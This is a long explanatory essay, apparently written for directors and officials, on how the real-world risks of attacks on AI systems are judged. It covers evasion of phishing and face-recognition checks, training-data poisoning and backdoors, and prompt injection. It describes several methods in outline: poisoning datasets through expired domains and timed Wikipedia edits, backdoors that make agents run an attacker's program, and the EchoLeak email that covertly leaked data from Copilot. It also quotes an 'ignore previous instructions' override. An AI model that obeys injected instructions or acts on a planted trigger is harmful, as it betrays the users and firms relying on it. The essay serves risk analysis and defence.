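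Nobody appears to have tested whether vividness distorts judgements about attacks on AI. The Microsoft team only guessed that memories of Tay explained the fear of poisoning. Their interviews also offer some evidence against the effect, since no organisation ranked physical adversarial examples first even though the stop sign had been famous for years, though few of them had any reason to worry about road signs. A researcher could easily test the effect by showing half of a group of directors the stop-sign video, giving the other half the same facts in writing, and asking both halves how many such attacks they expect in the coming year. The video might lower the estimates if directors thought it was a stunt.

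The research literature could mislead an adviser in a similar way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. It found that 63% reported experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals are known to be active.

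### Phishing pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues, who come from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, wanted to know what attackers do in practice. They claim that attackers alter inputs through guesswork and experience, without the mathematics that produced the stickers on the stop sign. The title of their paper is easy to misread as a claim that nobody attacks AI systems, which is false. A fake login page with a blurred logo is an altered input that a model misjudges, so it is evasion, as the stop sign was.

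Apruzzese and colleagues started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they say they found no evidence of a real incident stemming from adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because a news story can describe an evasion without using either term, and victims can't report an evasion they never notice.

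Their second and better source was the records of a working phishing detector, which a security company let them use. The detector uses several image models to check whether a web page is imitating a well-known brand. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these and stopped once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were hard to classify for innocent reasons, such as a company's new logo.

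The tricks on the 100 pages were simple, and some pages used more than one. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, used a blurry logo on 23 and cropped something on 20. Others stretched the logo or left it out, and one asked visitors for their "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. This is a serious gap, because a skilled attacker would want the detector to be confident that a page was harmless, and the detector would not have sent such a page to the analysts. The researchers also picked out the 100 pages by looking at screenshots, so they would probably have missed changes designed to be invisible. They admit that they "cannot make such claims with certainty", since a page made with gradients may look the same as one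 made by educated guessing, and they say the only sure way to tell would be to ask the attacker.

A later paper, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), describes this result differently. It says the detector had over 9,000 "false negatives" in one month, which would mean phishing pages it had let through. The original paper says only that the detector was uncertain about them. Apruzzese is an author of both papers, so even someone close to the evidence can blur this distinction. An official who read only the later paper would think phishers had beaten a commercial product 9,000 times in a month.

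Later papers have also stretched the finding to other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade software that watches networks for intruders. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the same work but notes that it was not mainly about network intrusion. Because both papers cite Apruzzese, an adviser who finds the claim in all three does not have three independent confirmations of it.

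### Facebook's defences and a contest

A laboratory attack usually has to beat only one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer on Facebook has to get through four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, so it tends to block anyone who sends a rapid series of test queries. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third checks whether it behaves like a spammer's, for example by posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of the post, and it is mostly there that Facebook uses the kind of model researchers attack.

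A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. Spammers also need to post in volume, because a single post earns almost nothing, and the earlier layers are good at detecting volume. This account comes from the company itself and includes no figures for how much spam still gets through. But it does show why a board can learn little about the whole system from a high success rate against a single content model.

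The paper's other main case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. Teams could send unlimited queries, but ties went to the team that had sent fewer. Four teams got every page past every detector.

| Final rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
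| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries. The winning pair used the fewest but finished last, after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, finished in 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries hides the time and expertise an attack takes, and they put the winners' effort at eight times that of the third-placed contestant. That figure is too precise. Two people working for 42 days is seven times one person working for 12, and only if everybody worked every day. The winners said they had waited to see how others did, and nobody recorded their hours.

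The fourth team probably automated its attack, which used thousands of queries but little human labour. The winners had also considered a method that needs many queries, copying the detectors, and gave it up only because the contest rewarded using few. An automated attack can therefore be more practical than manual tricks when queries are free, and less practical when they are not.

### The argument from attackers' costs

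There is an economic reason to expect crude attacks. An attacker wants money or access, and if a blurred logo gets a page past the detector, spending weeks on anything better would be a waste. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing in common for a defender to recognise, rather than in calculating an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

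The phishing pages fit this argument, and so does a 2020 malware contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe in an appendix. The winners deliberately chose simple, known techniques. They hid each of 50 malicious programs inside another program and got them all past every detector, including one that stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the contest.

But if defenders learn to read blurred logos, the crude method will stop working and a better one may become worth the effort. A phishing page also has to fool people as well as a detector, and crude changes can make that harder. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 people. Participants were better at spotting the evasive pages taken from the July 2022 sample than ordinary phishing pages. Of four alterations that the researchers made themselves, only added typing errors were clearly easier to notice. The participants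 knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. Still, a phisher who blurs a logo may lose some victims, and so has some reason to put effort into a subtler method.

An attacker can also be systematic without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This method falls between guesswork and the stop-sign method, and an investigator who found the finished file might not be able to tell which method produced it.

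The evidence shows only that phishers were using simple tricks against one commercial detector in 2022, and that some of those tricks led to uncertain classifications. It is reasonable to expect the same wherever simple tricks still work. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that nobody can prove it yet.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

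A crude method can still do a lot of damage. In 2021 the Chinese press reported that two people in Shanghai had got past the face-recognition check on a government tax system. They bought high-quality photographs of other people's faces, along with personal details, on the black market, and used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. The system checked for these movements to confirm that a live person was present. The pair then used a doctored phone to send the system the videos instead of the picture from the phone's camera. They used the false identities to set up shell companies and issue fake tax invoices.

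The invoices had a total face value of about 500 million yuan, or roughly $76 million. Some later accounts mistakenly describe this sum as the money the pair collected. Sellers of fake invoices normally earn only a fraction of the face value, so neither the pair's profit nor the loss to the state is clear. The sum is still one of the largest connected with any known evasion of an AI system.

The case fits the argument from costs, since the fraudsters bought what they needed and didn't have to compute gradients. It also fits a point Gilmer and colleagues had made three years earlier, that an attacker who must get past both a camera and a human guard needs a disguise good enough for both, but can show the camera anything if there is no guard. Nobody was watching in this case, so a crudely animated photograph was enough.

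Real attackers use simple methods, as a director may have heard, but evasion can still be a serious problem. The damage depends mainly on what the model protects, and here anyone who got a stolen photograph past a single face check could issue invoices. The phone trick was partly an ordinary attack, so the fix need not involve a better model. Checking whether the video came from a real camera, or limiting how much a new company could invoice, would have made the fraud much harder.

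### Whether AI agents have changed the costs

The 2022 argument rests on what skilled work used to cost, and AI agents now do much of that work. The most relevant case from 2026 is an AI-enabled attack on AI. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails containing harmless text hidden from the recipient. The text makes an email look innocent to filters, including those that use AI. The attackers used language models to mass-produce the emails.

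Barracuda sells email protection, and the summary doesn't include how many of the emails reached anyone. If its account is right, though, AI made an old trick easier. Spammers were padding junk email with innocent words twenty years ago, and a language model can write different padding for every message. That solves the problem Berlin considered resource-intensive, which weakens his argument somewhat, but the attackers in this case still didn't need a sophisticated method.

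There is less evidence about whether agents can carry out sophisticated attacks. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published AutoAdvExBench, a test in which AI agents try to break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects, and another broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. But the agents had the full code of each defence, which a phisher attacking a commercial detector would not have.

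Agents help with some parts of an attack much more than others. They can supply programming and expertise, but a stolen bank card still costs money, and Facebook's first layer can still detect a burst of automated queries. Cheaper labour also doesn't let outsiders see inside a network-monitoring model or query it freely, and *A No-Defense Defense*, published in May 2026, still calls gradient-based attacks on network monitoring impractical for those two reasons.

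In the 2021 contest, the fourth-placed team saved labour by sending thousands of queries, while the winners needed fewer queries because they knew in detail how web pages work. An AI agent with the same knowledge could save both labour and queries, which suggests that the argument could fail here first. Running the contest again with current agents, and recording the queries, hours and computing costs, would show how close attackers are to saving both.

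## The fear of poisoned training data

Someone who poisons a model's training data may only have to succeed once to make the model malfunction for as long as people use it, whereas a phisher who blurs a logo has to fool the detector again with every new page. In the 2020 interviews, more organisations named poisoning as their worst fear than any other attack. The danger depends on where a model's data comes from, so some of these organisations were probably too worried and others not worried enough.

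### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day, users had it posting racist abuse. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability.

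Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported a common theory that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay learned what it repeated. This was poisoning if Tay went on to use their phrases in conversations with other people. If it only repeated them on request, the users had found a badly designed feature and planted nothing in its training data. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

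Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their case studies of real attacks because people had carried out the attack by hand. That seems a weak reason, since poisoned data written by hand can work as well as poisoned data written by a program. A better reason to be careful with the example is that Tay learned, while in use, from any stranger who wrote to it. A hospital that trains a model once, on its own scans, doesn't give strangers that opportunity, so its directors can learn very little from Tay about their own risk.

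### Why poisoning looks unlikely for most firms

Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning close to zero. They note that it often failed even in tests that favoured the attacker, and argue that anyone who has to alter a lot of data could put the effort to better use. A firm can also protect itself by checking who labels its data and how. They recommend, for example, digital signatures. When somebody labels a training example, the firm uses a secret key to compute a code from the example and its label. If anyone later changes either one, the code no longer matches.

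The attacker then has to act before the firm signs the data. They could doctor an example so that it does harm even with the correct label. They could also get a job as a labeller and mislabel enough examples to matter without getting caught, which is harder if several people label each one. Either way, the attacker can only affect new data, so the firm can go back to an earlier version of the data and retrain.

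Raff and colleagues also searched for real cases and found almost none. They list two under poisoning. One, a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition, is really evasion. The other is the face-recognition company that left its data open to anyone, but they mention no sign that anybody altered it.

Signatures show that a record hasn't changed since the firm signed it, but not that it was trustworthy when signed. The labelling workers in Grosse's 2022 survey who sabotaged their own work would have produced bad labels with valid signatures. The simulated thief poisoned a bank's fraud model with genuine payments that the bank itself recorded and judged legitimate. Rolling back helps only if somebody notices the problem. Above all, these safeguards suit a firm that collects and labels its own examples, whereas language models learn from billions of unlabelled web pages written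 by strangers.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could. They began with image datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. Each user of the list downloads the pictures anew from those addresses. But website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name can put a different picture at the old address.

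For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The team bought some expired domains to find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The team sent back only an error message. They then tested poisoning on a private copy, and found that replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

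Their other attack was on Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot program would reach a given article. A vandal who edits just before that moment gets the false text into the snapshot, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. The team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected Wikipedia's limits on edits and bans on abusive users to keep the real figure lower.

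The obvious defence for the image datasets is to publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that users can discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted it. But websites resize and re-encode pictures all the time, so requiring an exact match discards far more harmless pictures than poisoned ones. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched exactly.

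Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison training data and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it. A low price doesn't make an attack common, because a criminal who could spend $60 on poisoning a dataset might get a quicker return from phishing.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That was reassuring, because the largest models learn from so much text that even 0.1% would be an enormous amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

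The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The larger models learned from more text, as is normal. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger word and behave normally otherwise.

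The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the data, far more documents would be needed. Poisoning 0.1% of a 12-billion-token dataset, for example, would take 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents at the average length of 1,680 tokens.

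| Training data | Documents needed at a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | about 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 6 million | not tested |

Larger datasets protect a model if attackers must poison a fixed share of the training data. But they may help attackers who need only a fixed number of pages, because a developer that collects more of the web is more likely to pick up their 250 pages.

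Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. This backdoor was more harmful because its trigger made the model comply with dangerous requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters to firms that fine-tune a model on examples written by contractors, because one dishonest contractor could write many of them.

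### What 250 documents did not show

The result reached business readers quickly. Fortune covered it in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025), although the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the largest commercial models are far bigger. In December 2026, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) was still introducing the subject to IT managers with the claim that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. A director who sees only the headlines might conclude that 250 bad records could ruin any model the firm owns.

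In fact the poisoned models worked normally unless somebody typed the trigger word. Damage to a model's general quality seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones became at predicting ordinary text. Their results roughly fitted a formula:

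quality lost ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

The values of *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. If *a* were 0.5, an attacker with a hundredth of the share of training data would do a tenth of the damage. The share therefore matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse, and 250 documents among billions should do very little damage of this kind.

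Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors in the original training data would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. In its account of the study, Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

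### Experiments in 2026

Two research teams have since worked on these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, concluded that attackers could get text into the training data through public discussion areas on other people's websites. An attacker may therefore not need to buy a domain or edit Wikipedia. The team also developed a way to estimate how much planted text would survive a developer's collection and filtering.

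*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned the original training data of small language models, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything.

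The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a buyer's routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

But 0.1% of this dataset was roughly 500,000 documents. When the team tried 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Nobody has tested the file-path trigger with so few documents, and the success rate rose with model size, so the number needed for a large commercial model could be higher or lower. An adviser who quotes "250 documents" for every kind of backdoor is claiming much more than the evidence supports.

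### Propaganda in chatbot answers

Officials are more likely to have heard of poisoning through reports about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier warning by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this practice "LLM grooming".

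In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33.5% of answers, rejected them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, running them from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Those references tended to appear in data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using the few sources they could find and that there was little evidence of grooming. They also described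 their study as small.

The two results are compatible. NewsGuard picked stories that the network was already spreading, so its 33.5% figure is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, similarly argues that propaganda does best on obscure subjects where it has little competition. Finding a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, either. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that earlier research suggests hostile states may target such gaps deliberately.

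Neither study shows that propaganda changed the models. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that links to a Pravda page has probably found it in a search. In that case nobody has poisoned its training data, and the company can fix the answer by blocking the site, which wouldn't work if the model had learned the story in training. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking the same questions with web search turned off.

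The best evidence on training data came later, from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train models, and signs that language models had absorbed them. This makes it more plausible that the propaganda reached some models, but not that it changed many answers, because developers filter the archive and also train models on other accounts of the same events. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, nevertheless writes as though the Kremlin were already training language models to repeat its claims. Officials who rely on that wording will think this effect has been proven, when it is only likely that the Kremlin intends it.

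### The search for a confirmed case

Several groups openly tried to poison AI systems in 2026. In January, a project called Poison Fountain began offering website owners faulty computer code to hide in their pages for AI companies to collect. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's members are said to work for major AI companies, but it was unclear how many websites would join or whether developers could easily filter the code out.

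AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes how groups like one on Reddit with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can pick up a false claim from a web page without any change to the underlying model.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist and lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, in an hour for less than $100, as TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). A criminal would then have to persuade firms to install the altered copy. The security company Forcepoint showed that hidden text on a web page can enter an AI agent's long-term memory and that the agent may treat it as fact weeks later, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

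None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider damaging a commercial language model through its training data. That is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. The sabotage by labelling workers, who were insiders, is a better documented kind of poisoning than anything on this list.

### Which firms should worry

A firm can roughly gauge its exposure by asking who can write to the data, whether the model keeps learning, and who trained the base model (the general model that others adapt). "Data" should include any documents the model looks up when it answers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) counts corrupting such documents as poisoning, and gives the example of a support tool that answers employees' questions from a company's internal documentation. The firms in this table are invented.

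| Firm and system | Who can write to the data | Keeps learning? | Who trained the base model | Chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: model that reads its own scans | A few staff | No | The hospital | Low |
| Manufacturer: assistant that looks up internal manuals | Any employee | No, but the manuals change | An AI company | Moderate, mostly from insiders |
| Bank: fraud model | Anyone who can make a payment | Yes, from recent payments | The bank | High |
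| Retailer: chatbot that learns from customers | Anyone | Yes | An AI company | High |
| Software firm: coding agent built on a downloaded model | Unknown | No | A stranger on the internet | Unknown |

The hospital's directors would overrate poisoning if they spent heavily on it because of Tay or the 250 documents. Signed records and a second labeller would deal with most of the danger. The bank's directors would underrate it if they accepted a near-zero probability calculated for the average firm, because any payment a thief makes may be used in the next round of training. The bank needs limits on how far a few customers' recent payments can shift the model, and earlier versions it can restore.

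The manufacturer needs to control who can edit its manuals, which is an ordinary security job. If someone plants a false instruction, the firm can delete it and the assistant will stop using it, whereas a model that has learned something false may need retraining. The retailer could avoid most of its risk by having staff check conversations before the chatbot learns from them.

The table covers only the probability of an attack, and the loss depends on what the model is allowed to do. A poisoned chatbot might insult a customer, while a poisoned coding agent could give an attacker control of the firm's computers. The software firm can't inspect the billions of pages its model was trained on, but it can choose a supplier that says how it selects its data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes how the developers of a European language model removed the Pravda network's sites before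 training. Hu and colleagues recommend that firms also restrict which commands an agent can run and have a person approve the risky ones. These measures would help even if the model were already poisoned and nobody ever detected it.

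## Prompt injection treated as a flaw that can be fixed

The main official advice on prompt injection is also to restrict what an agent can do, so that it causes less harm when something goes wrong. The advice came with a warning from David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that advises organisations on computer security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C told security professionals that many of their colleagues were confusing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that has a reliable fix. A director who makes the same mistake may pay for a prompt injection fix that doesn't exist.

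### The cure for SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers type their surname to find their orders. The program pastes the surname into a ready-made query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the surname begins and ends. A visitor can end the surname early by typing a quotation mark, and the database will treat whatever follows as part of the query. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the query selects every order where the surname is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

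A parameterised query fixes this. The program sends the database a query with a gap in it, `WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname, so it searches for a customer with the surname `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The visitor can't get around this by rewording the input, because the database never interprets that text as commands.

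Developers still had to apply the fix for SQL injection everywhere, and that took a long time. The security company Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that the attack still turned up 27 years later. David C puts the peak at around 2010 and says the flaw is now rare in websites. A director who remembers those years may well think of SQL injection as a problem that developers learned to fix.

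### Why a language model has no such boundary

David C's example of prompt injection is a system that helps recruiters by giving a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, the candidate's text has worked as a command, just as the visitor's did on the shop's website.

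But the recruiter's developers have no equivalent of the gap in the query. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts which token is likely to come next. It has no tokens reserved for commands and others for material to assess. The developers can put labels around the CV and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, and David C cites research at Microsoft in which such marking made injection harder. But the labels are also text, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat them as a boundary, whereas a database enforces its boundary every time.

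Developers also cannot fix prompt injection by training a model to ignore every request in the material it reads. An employee may ask an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant then has to act on the sender's request, and the only difference between a customer's question and an attacker's trick may be whether the employee would have wanted it answered.

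David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, still described it as an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Decision-makers who believe that a complete cure is already on sale are therefore mistaken, though it is not a factual error to expect that researchers will eventually find one.

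### From security staff to the budget

David C describes this mistake among security professionals, especially those with experience of protecting web applications. The evidence comes from David C's conversations with them, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Some specialists clearly don't make it, including the interviewee who told Thurner and colleagues that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed yet.

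The press soon applied the warning to more people. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* attributed the comparison to "many users", and CIR Magazine's *Firms warned over AI vulnerability misunderstanding* presented the misunderstanding to risk managers as a problem for companies in general. Neither article cites a survey of users or firms.

No study appears to have asked budget holders whether they believe prompt injection can be fixed, so this account of how they come to believe it is an inference. Even to directors who know nothing about SQL, a security manager who says prompt injection is "like SQL injection" implies that the firm can pay for a repair and close the matter. The directors may then wait for the supplier to issue a patch, as suppliers usually do for software flaws. They may approve a filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore previous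 instructions", although an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. They may also buy a product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether. David C advises readers to beware of any product that makes this promise, and writes that "those owning the risk" need to know that no product or appliance can fully remove it.

A filter that catches most attacks can be worth buying. But buying one does harm if directors treat it as a reason to give the assistant more power, such as access to the payroll or permission to pay suppliers.

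Some of the coverage could make a director too pessimistic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C as arguing that detection, training and marking are "doomed to failure", but the original describes them as a vibrant area of research and recommends some of them for making attacks harder. Computer Weekly says that, according to most objective authorities, the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using language models. David C says only that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. That might rule out a model that releases payments by itself, but it is unlikely to rule out one that suggests titles for meeting notes.

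### The confusable deputy

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that has powers an outsider lacks and mistakenly uses them for the outsider's benefit. The recruiter's system fits the description, since it can put candidates through to interview and a candidate can't. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but they can't fully fix it in a language model, which is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

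A firm that accepts this will plan for some attacks to succeed. David C tells designers to assume that a successful attacker could do whatever the model's tools allow. It follows that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and the software developer Simon Willison. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the firm's files and email them out, because few firms would let the stranger do that.

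In Infosecurity Magazine, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam similarly compared AI agents to employees, whom outsiders can also trick. Firms don't expect any product to make staff impossible to deceive, so they limit what each person can approve alone and keep records of what they do. David C recommends keeping such records for language models too, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning.

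### An email assistant with and without the power to send files

Suppose a firm's assistant can read incoming email, search the firm's documents, draft replies and send messages with files attached. An attacker emails an employee, and the text contains instructions to find confidential contracts and send them to an outside address. In the safer version, the assistant has lost the ability to send anything, so the employee has to attach the files and press the button. With invented figures for one year, the risk exposure is:

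| Version of the assistant | Chance that an attacker manipulates it | Loss if that happens | Risk exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can send files | 5% | €2,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Cannot send anything | 5% | €40,000 | €2,000 |

Both versions use the same model, which is just as easy to confuse in either one. In the safer version, a manipulated assistant can still mislead the employee, for example by leaving an urgent message out of a summary, which accounts for the €2,000 of residual risk.

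Nobody knows the chance of manipulation, but the firm doesn't need to know it to judge how much the change helps. Both rows use the same percentage, so removing the permission cuts the exposure by 98% whether the chance is 1% or 20%. The firm does need to estimate the chance when it compares the money saved with the cost of having staff send their own files.

As a compromise, the firm could let the assistant send files only to colleagues. That prevents a direct leak, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could still use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. The firm could also have the employee confirm each message. This helps if people check carefully, but tired or busy people approve things they shouldn't, and even a careful person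 may miss information that an attacker has hidden in an innocent-looking reply.

The example also assumes that the firm knows every way information can leave. A system without a "send" button can still leak information in ways the firm doesn't know about, as Microsoft discovered in 2025.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a vulnerability they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal confidential information from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email along with the firm's own documents. The employee didn't have to open a link or even read the email.

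*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers' email got past Microsoft's existing filter for detecting prompt injection. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but the application automatically contacted an outside computer when it displayed Copilot's answer, which let the information escape.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May and announced it on 11 June. It said it knew of no attack on customers, so there is no known case of EchoLeak harming anyone. Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than anyone to check, but a victim would probably have noticed nothing, because the researchers' email told Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral write that somebody had "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a working product. They are describing a demonstration by researchers, though a reader could mistake it for a theft.

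The severity scores could also mislead a board. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. These scores reflect how bad a vulnerability is if somebody exploits it, not how likely that is, so a board can't use them as a measure of risk exposure.

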